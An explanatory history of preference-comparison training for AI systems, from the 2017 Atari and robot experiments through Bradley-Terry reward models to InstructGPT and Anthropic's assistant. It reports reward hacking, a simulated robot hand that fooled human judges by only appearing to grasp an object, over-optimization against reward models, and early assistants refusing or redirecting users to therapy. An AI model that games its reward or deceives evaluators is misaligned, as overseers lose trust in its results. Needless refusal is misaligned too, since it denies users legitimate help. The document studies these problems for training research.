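# How pairwise preference comparisons became the default feedback for training language models

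## Learning a goal from human choices: the 2017 experiments

A pairwise preference comparison is a judgment about which of two outputs is better. Companies use such judgments to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks one, and the company uses many thousands of these picks to adjust how the model writes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the systems that depend heavily on data from human labelers, people who judge outputs for pay. The practice is older than chat assistants. In 2017, a group from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach simulated robots to move and programs to play old Atari games, by having people compare pairs of video clips a second or two long.

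### Goals without a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, which is close to random at first. Over many attempts, training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

In reinforcement learning, someone has to write the formula that assigns rewards. This is easy for a video game, where the formula can use the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave a harder example, a robot learning to scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to judge from those whether the egg is well scrambled. A designer can write a rough substitute, but the agent will then pursue the substitute. Kaufmann,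 Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention examples of this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Some agents accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points.

A person can convey the goal without writing a formula for it. They can demonstrate the task, and the agent either imitates the demonstration or infers a reward that would explain it. This fails when the person cannot do the task, and few people can steer a simulated body that has dozens of joints and does not resemble their own. A person can also watch the agent and give feedback, either as a rating, which scores one piece of behavior by itself, or as a comparison, which says which of two pieces of behavior is better.

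People can use their judgment to rate or compare an agent's attempts at a task even if they lack the skill to demonstrate it well. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained an agent by scoring its actions, then tried the task themselves and did worse than the agent. An agent that only imitates its trainers will struggle to outperform them.

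### Attempts before 2017

The scoring method in that experiment descends from TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone built at the University of Texas and described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent learned to predict the trainer's signal for any action, then took the action with the highest prediction. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. All the later methods described here also learn a model of the human's judgment and use it to guide the agent.

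Comparisons entered the field in 2011, when two groups independently proposed training agents from preferences. One of the groups, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, soon refined its method in *APRIL* (2012). They had in mind swarms of small robots, where the desired behavior belongs to the whole swarm and nobody knows what to reward in a single robot. Their agent showed an expert one complete run at a time, and the expert said whether it beat the best run so far. After about fifteen answers, the agent caught up with a method that started from an expert's demonstration. They tested it on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. A fixed rule stood in for the expert, and in the cancer problem it preferred whichever run ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity.

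Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked about pairs of shorter clips that began from the same situation, reasoning that a short clip is easier to judge than a whole run. Their expert was also a program, which already had a good policy. They found that the choice of pairs mattered a great deal on some problems. On the hill-climbing car, 50 well-chosen pairs worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Two years later Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, applied preference learning to a physical robot, the small humanoid Nao.

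By 2014 researchers had the short clips, the pairwise question and the learned model of what the person wants, but they lacked scale. Their methods typically described behavior through a limited set of features and assumed that the person's preferences were a simple function of those features. Christiano and colleagues replaced both the policy and the model of the person's preferences with deep neural networks, which can learn from raw screen images. They also put the questions to real people, most of whom knew nothing about the algorithm. They said that their basic approach was the same as that of Akrour's group and that their way of asking questions closely followed Wilson's.

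### The training loop

Two networks, the policy and the reward model, both perform poorly at first and learn at the same time. The reward model takes in a moment of the agent's behavior and outputs a number.

The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a program cuts its behavior into clips of one to two seconds and pairs them up. The system draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. It keeps three copies of the reward model, each trained on a different sample of people's past answers, and sends people only the pairs where the copies' predictions differ most about which clip a person would choose. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

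The person saw the two clips side by side and chose one of four answers: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed, not how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors were given a line or two about each robot's goal (the Cheetah, for instance, should move to the right as fast as possible), and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" answers were discarded.

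The reward model then trains on all the answers collected so far, or, for Atari, on the latest 3,000. Training uses a 1952 formula called the Bradley-Terry model to adjust its predictions so that the clip the person preferred tends to get the higher total. The policy keeps learning through an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses the reward model's predictions in place of a score. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of behavior, which supply new clips for people to compare. The processes run in parallel, so the agent never has to wait for an answer.

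The researchers tried to prevent the agent from learning the goal from anything other than human choices. In the Atari games, they painted over the part of the screen that shows the score, because a network could otherwise have read the reward from it. They also stopped telling the agent when a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, since that also reveals something about the goal.

The reward model saves human effort. Without it, a person would have to watch everything the agent did to supply the reward. The Atari agents played each game for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours at 15 steps per second of play. The reward model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern in the person's choices, and can then score the remaining millions of steps by itself.

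Christiano and colleagues reported that people saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions, while the conference version of their abstract gives about 0.1%. The 1% bound fits the Atari runs better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.55%.

### What the agents learned

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward formula. The researchers hid the formula from the agent and used it only to measure the result. They also ran versions in which a program answered the questions perfectly according to the hidden reward, to show how much human error affected the results.

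On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Each answer took three to five seconds, so each task needed less than an hour of human work. Human answers generally ranged from half as useful to just as useful as perfect answers generated from the true reward. But on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

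The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of perfect answers or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer perfect answers. On the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human answers beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score. Enduro awards points only when the car passes another one, which rarely happens with random driving, but people also gave credit for getting closer.

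Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and on two of the eight robot tasks one of the authors did the judging for lack of time. The finding that untrained people can teach such agents is probably right, but it rests on fewer runs than readers might assume from the graphs.

The researchers also taught behaviors for which no reward formula existed, giving all the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and the Enduro car learned to keep level with traffic instead of overtaking it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. Staff also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand, which worked, but they considered the result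 much less elegant. The backflip is only one example, but it illustrates the kind of goal the method suits, one that people recognize easily but struggle to define.

### Where it failed

On Qbert, a game about hopping between colored blocks, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing. An agent trained on perfect answers did eventually come near the normal level of play, which suggests that the problem was what people could make out in the clips, not the learning algorithm. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post about the project, lists Breakout as a second outright failure.

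The Pong failure had a different cause. In one test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so their rallies never ended. Human error cannot explain this, because the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. The reward model had seen only the clumsy play of an untrained agent. Once the policy reached situations that no comparison had covered, the model's predictions were guesses, and the policy trained on them. The researchers concluded that people need to keep making comparisons while the agent learns.

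New human answers do not help when the person giving them is fooled. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. That solved the problem for one task, but in general the policy still learns whatever earns the judges' approval, including behavior that only looks right.

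In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on the weak Atari results by combining comparisons with demonstrations. They trained agents first on recorded human play and then on comparisons, counting the recordings as better than anything the agents did. Across nine games, this method beat imitation alone in seven and human play in two.

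### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25. The 5,000 or so human answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that because the two costs were already similar, there was little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

Riad Akrour, who led the 2012 and 2014 work, does not accept that. In a talk looking back on the field, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), he called the 500 or more answers that deep-learning versions need unrealistic, and orders of magnitude more than the older methods required. Counting only answers is a little unfair to the 2017 design, which used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2012 method but less than ten times as much human time, because its clips were much shorter. But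 Akrour is concerned with systems that one person adapts to their own wishes, such as one that helps a farmer decide when to water and fertilize, and few farmers will answer 500 questions. A company that pays labelers to train one model for all its users can spread the cost over many more people.

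## How the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, but the people who trained the 2017 agents only chose between outputs. The Bradley-Terry model gets numbers from these choices by treating each one as noisy evidence about the hidden scores of the two outputs. It assumes that the further one output's score is above the other's, the more often people will pick it. Companies that train chat assistants apply the same model to written answers.

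### The formula

Write r(A) for the score of output A. The probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Larger leads bring the probability closer to 100% but never all the way.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived it from a general rule of choice, in which each option has a weight and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on offer. With two options whose weights are exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)), Luce's rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way on a different scale. Anthropic's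 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts one unit of reward score into about 174 Elo points. A chess player rated 174 points above another should win about 73% of the games between them, leaving draws aside.

The formula follows from requiring only that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Hamilton and colleagues credit this argument to a 1955 paper by Good. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each output can have a score, and the log odds of A beating B are A's score minus B's. Converting the log odds back into a probability gives the formula above.

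For example, suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The odds in each case are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So A's reward is 1 higher than B's, B's is 1 higher than C's, and A's must be 2 higher than C's. That makes A's odds against C about 7.3, a probability of 88%. The model predicts this without anyone comparing A with C, which is why it needs so few comparisons, but people's actual choices may differ.

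The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results.

### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model for language is a network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a score. For each recorded comparison, the training loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

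The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. The correction for each pair is proportional to the probability the network gave to the rejected answer, so pairs it already predicts correctly and confidently have little effect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

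Training data has far fewer comparisons per answer than chess has games per player. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The site's 130 chatbots had averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each, enough to estimate a separate score for each one. In training data, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so its score depends mostly on what the network has learned from similar answers.

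Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Each request has its own arbitrary zero point, because people normally compare answers to the same request, and their choices don't show whether a good poem should outscore a good recipe. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling a gap from 1 to 2, for example, raises the higher-scored answer's predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. The scale of the scores therefore depends on how consistently people choose. An answer that never loses has no best finite score, because a higher score always fits the choices slightly better.

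The zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, so Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled them to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. This made training steadier, but the rewards the policy received no longer translated directly into probabilities of being chosen.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" changed the formula to allow for careless answers. It assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. In the plain formula, a gap of 10 between two clips' scores gives the lower-scoring clip a 1-in-22,000 chance of being chosen, so one mistaken choice on such a pair produces a loss of 10. With the correction, the loss on any pair stays below 3.

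| Score gap | Elo points | Chance of being chosen | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 869 | 99% | 94% |

The model extends to more than two outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts and applied Luce's rule. The probability of choosing a text is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. (The loss printed in the paper is missing a minus sign.) A labeler can also rank K outputs from best to worst, and the trainer can split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. A labeler who misreads one output may get every pair containing it wrong, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

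### Testing the assumptions

The formula gives each output one number, regardless of who is judging or what they are looking for. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a policy on a reward learned from people's judgments, Lambert says this number has to reflect factors including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeler's culture and the design of the screen they used.

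Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested this on Anthropic's public data, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, without telling it which goal lay behind which comparison. The results showed that the data lacked some information, and the scores were more uncertain where the two goals conflicted, a conflict that a single score per answer had hidden. Penalizing that uncertainty made the model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, requests designed to get around safety training.

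Scores on a line also rule out cycles. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C, a property called transitivity. But three people who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their choices are combined. Suppose one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the scores reflect none of the three majorities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the model wastes data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that an exact fit exists only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero, whereas in this example they add up to about 2.1.

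It is less clear how often cycles occur in practice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that statistical models able to represent cycles predicted new human votes from Chatbot Arena hardly any better than those that cannot. The second study is more relevant because people cast the votes, but it compares whole chatbots, and averaging over many requests could hide cycles among individual answers. Cycles probably do less harm than mixing different people's preferences.

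Luce's rule also requires the odds between two outputs to stay the same whatever else is on offer, and near-duplicates break this. Someone who likes a poem and a joke equally may still pick the joke half the time when choosing between it and two almost identical poems, while Luce's rule predicts a third. Similarity can also cause problems when only two outputs are compared. If two copies of an essay differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the correct copy. This produces a huge score gap, even though both copies would do about equally well against a different essay. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that the independence assumption fails on Arena for chatbots that resemble each other, but could not determine from the votes whether the cause was similarity itself or differences between voters.

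Finally, the model assumes that all labelers share one scale. If 60% of people strongly prefer A and the other 40% strongly prefer B, A wins 60% of comparisons. If everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten, A also wins 60%. The model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's in both cases, although in the first case choosing A goes against the strong preference of 40% of people. More pairwise comparisons do not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a mixed group's underlying preferences cannot be recovered from pairwise comparisons, and that recovering them requires rankings of three or more outputs.

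Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people's preferences differ and every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by an old voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each output wins. It can therefore rank one output above another that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores put B first and predict that A beats B only 42% of the time. Without C in the data, A would come first. Labelers who understood this could also gain by misreporting their preferences.

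Labelers often disagree. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers made the same choice only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but the Bradley-Terry model treats both as noise.

### Agreement is not importance

Even if everyone agreed, a score gap would measure how reliably people choose one answer, not how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. This matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. They proved that no method using only choices can always find the best language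 model, because choices don't show which improvements are worth more.

Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example is more persuasive than the two statistics they report. They asked labelers how much they would hypothetically pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 answers, each of which took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the logistic curve behind Bradley-Terry, which they count as evidence against the model. That inference is weak, because the formula describes repeated choices between the same two answers and does not restrict how the gap between answers varies across thousands of different pairs. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than one trained on choices, but the first model had the advantage of training on the quantity being predicted.

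### Do the scores predict choices?

Bai and colleagues checked the formula on comparisons held out of training, measuring how often people had picked the higher-scoring answer at each size of score gap. The results followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people picked the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than the curve predicted.

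This is good evidence that the scores are useful on familiar data, but it cannot confirm all the model's assumptions. The three-person cycle would pass the same check because the model predicts even odds for each pair, and the first answer wins half the time if the order is random. A shared bias would also pass. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the model perfectly.

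The scores became unreliable once a policy had been trained hard to raise them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy on one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one guiding the policy gave higher scores. They reported "significant failures of robustness" at scores much higher than those they had checked. The formula turns any gap between two scores into a probability, including gaps that no human choice has tested. The reward models were also less accurate when both answers scored highly, the kind of pair that a well-trained policy produces.

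### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but trains the language model on comparisons directly. In ordinary RLHF, the policy is trained to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as its output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The best policy for any reward r can be found by multiplying the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r shows that the reward for which a given policy is best equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is impractical to calculate because it involves every possible answer, but it cancels in a comparison because both answers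 respond to the same request and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a way to train the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Alternatives, and a defense

Some alternatives drop the single score and predict the winner of each pair directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposed a model that can represent cycles and tested it on artificial ones, built, for example, by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that human data contain many. Without a single score to maximize, training can instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-person cycle, that policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time. Another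 difficulty, noted in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), is that with early models of this kind, the work of ranking a set of candidate answers grows with the square of their number.

Another approach keeps one scale but replaces the single number with a probability for each possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this idea and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. On one of its four benchmarks, however, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored highest, with 68.3 against 65.3 for the best version of the new method. A smaller fix keeps the Bradley-Terry model but changes how much each comparison counts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights can make the scores consistent with majority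 choices between pairs.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to put answers in the correct order but doesn't need accurate probabilities, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the best answer the same. By this looser standard, Bradley-Terry is adequate but not necessary. They compared it with a simple classifier that predicts from an answer alone whether it won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifier generally did better and was more robust when many labels were wrong, while Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people.

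The defense works for their test, which kept the highest-scoring of 500 generated answers. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, which maximizes an average score. For example, one policy might always earn a score of 1, while another earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If the 3 is reduced to 1.2, the order of the answers stays the same, but the second policy's average falls to 0.6, below the first policy's. The order of the scores is enough only if training can pick the best answer to each request separately.

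None of these alternatives has displaced Bradley-Terry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common way to train reward models, and Lambert says that almost everyone reduces their data to a chosen and a rejected answer to use it. Some use it knowing that its assumptions are false. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, accepts that human preferences often contain cycles and uses Bradley-Terry as a "smooth surrogate" for them. It focuses on improving the data instead, by finding clusters of contradictory choices and correcting them or giving them less weight.

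## From text style to chat assistants: how the practice spread

Between 2019 and 2022, three papers from OpenAI and one from Anthropic applied the 2017 method, previously used on robots and Atari games, to written language. Some people who worked on the 2017 paper also worked on these. Paul Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the Anthropic one.

### Best of four

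Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues text, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Labelers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read a short excerpt from a book and four possible continuations of about a sentence each. In one task they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in another the most vividly descriptive. The researchers showed four continuations rather than two because the labeler had to read the excerpt anyway. They recorded only which continuation the labeler picked, not how the other three compared.

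Training on 5,000 of these choices was enough for people to prefer the model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for description. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. For sentiment, people also preferred the model's continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained to score well with a program that recognizes positive product reviews.

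Training against a reward can ruin a language model's prose. When the researchers trained a model to please the review program without any restraint, it wrote strings like "easily easily easily!" They prevented this with the KL penalty, which they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The policy's reward becomes

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the policy gives the text, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a summary ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the policy loses 0.23 points. That is about a quarter of the typical spread in scores, because the researchers had scaled the starting model's scores to a standard deviation of 1. Averaged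 over everything the policy writes, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text that people have compared. In the style tasks, it also kept the stories coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. During one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently but was trained to produce the text labelers liked least. Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

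The method worked less well for summaries. Labelers made 60,000 choices, picking each time from four summaries of a news article or a Reddit post, and they kept judging new outputs while the model trained. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

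One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The model had learned what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeler picked the same text only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time and guessing would give 25%.

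### Fewer options and closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the Reddit task but overhauled the labeling. They collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check quality. They paid labelers by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers.

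Labelers now saw two summaries. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. Then they read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The reward model trained only on which summary the labeler favored, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a certain one. The researchers used the confidence ratings mainly to pick out reliable comparisons for testing reward models. Removing low-confidence answers from the training data made the reward model worse.

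On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Some of the large apparent improvement on 2019 comes from the format, since guessing between two options gives 50% agreement. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. A majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers more often than a single labeler did (77% against 72%), but the team still usually collected one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

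Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of model at 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still beat the users' summaries about 65% of the time.

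But the 61-to-43 result does not isolate the value of comparisons. Both models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, but the one trained with comparisons also benefited from thousands of hours of carefully supervised judgment by paid labelers. A fair test would have required paying labelers to spend similar time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford it. They expected comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

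They tested the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly for the reward. They trained a series of policies with KL penalties of different strengths, then had labelers compare the outputs with the Reddit users' summaries. Policies that stayed fairly close to the starting model improved. As policies moved further away, labelers rated their summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward scores rose. This over-optimization has the same cause as the Pong failure of 2017, because in both cases the policy was producing outputs unlike any that people had compared.

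Summaries selected for a high ROUGE score, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, also stopped improving, and did so sooner and at a lower quality than those selected with the reward model trained on human judgments. But the reward model had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. When labelers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

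### Rankings for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers gave GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. About 40 contractors labeled the data after passing a screening test that included spotting sensitive content. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then collected judgments of outputs for 33,000 prompts.

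For each prompt, a labeler rated every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence. The labeler then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and the interface encouraged ties between outputs that seemed equally good. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, which they split into pairs, leaving out ties. They used the ratings to evaluate the finished models.

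With 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, 33,000 prompts give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same output up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step solved this. It also reduced computation, because the network processed each output only once.

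The result was InstructGPT. Labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of comparisons, because GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, whereas InstructGPT had learned from demonstrations as well as rankings. A more informative test is against a model of the same size trained on the demonstrations alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT received the rankings in addition to the demonstrations, so this doesn't show whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have worked better.

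The KL penalty also had limits. Training on the rankings made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. In experiments on the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength and still could not recover the losses on two reading tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked much better.

### A choice at every turn

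Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose one of two replies to continue from. In some chats they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower. The two datasets contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers could indicate how strong their preference was, and the researchers left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

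Anthropic supervised its labelers much less closely than OpenAI had. It chose workers for the quality of their writing, let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that variety would make up for inconsistency. Its researchers agreed with the workers 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Stiennon and colleagues, probably in part because an open conversation has no agreed criteria like those for a good summary. The noisy data still produced a capable assistant. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned against assuming the same for real-world tasks.

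The harmlessness data led some early models to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing was an easy way to score well on harmful requests. Workers had also always steered the chat toward the worse reply, so the data had few examples of a thoughtful response once a conversation had turned bad. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply. Both datasets used the same question format, but the change in what workers were asked to choose had a large effect on the models.

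They countered over-optimization mainly by collecting fresh data. About once a week, they retrained the reward model and policy and had crowdworkers compare the latest models' replies, much as the 2017 team had recommended after its Pong failure. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. Workers preferred the policy whose data included comparisons of newer models' replies.

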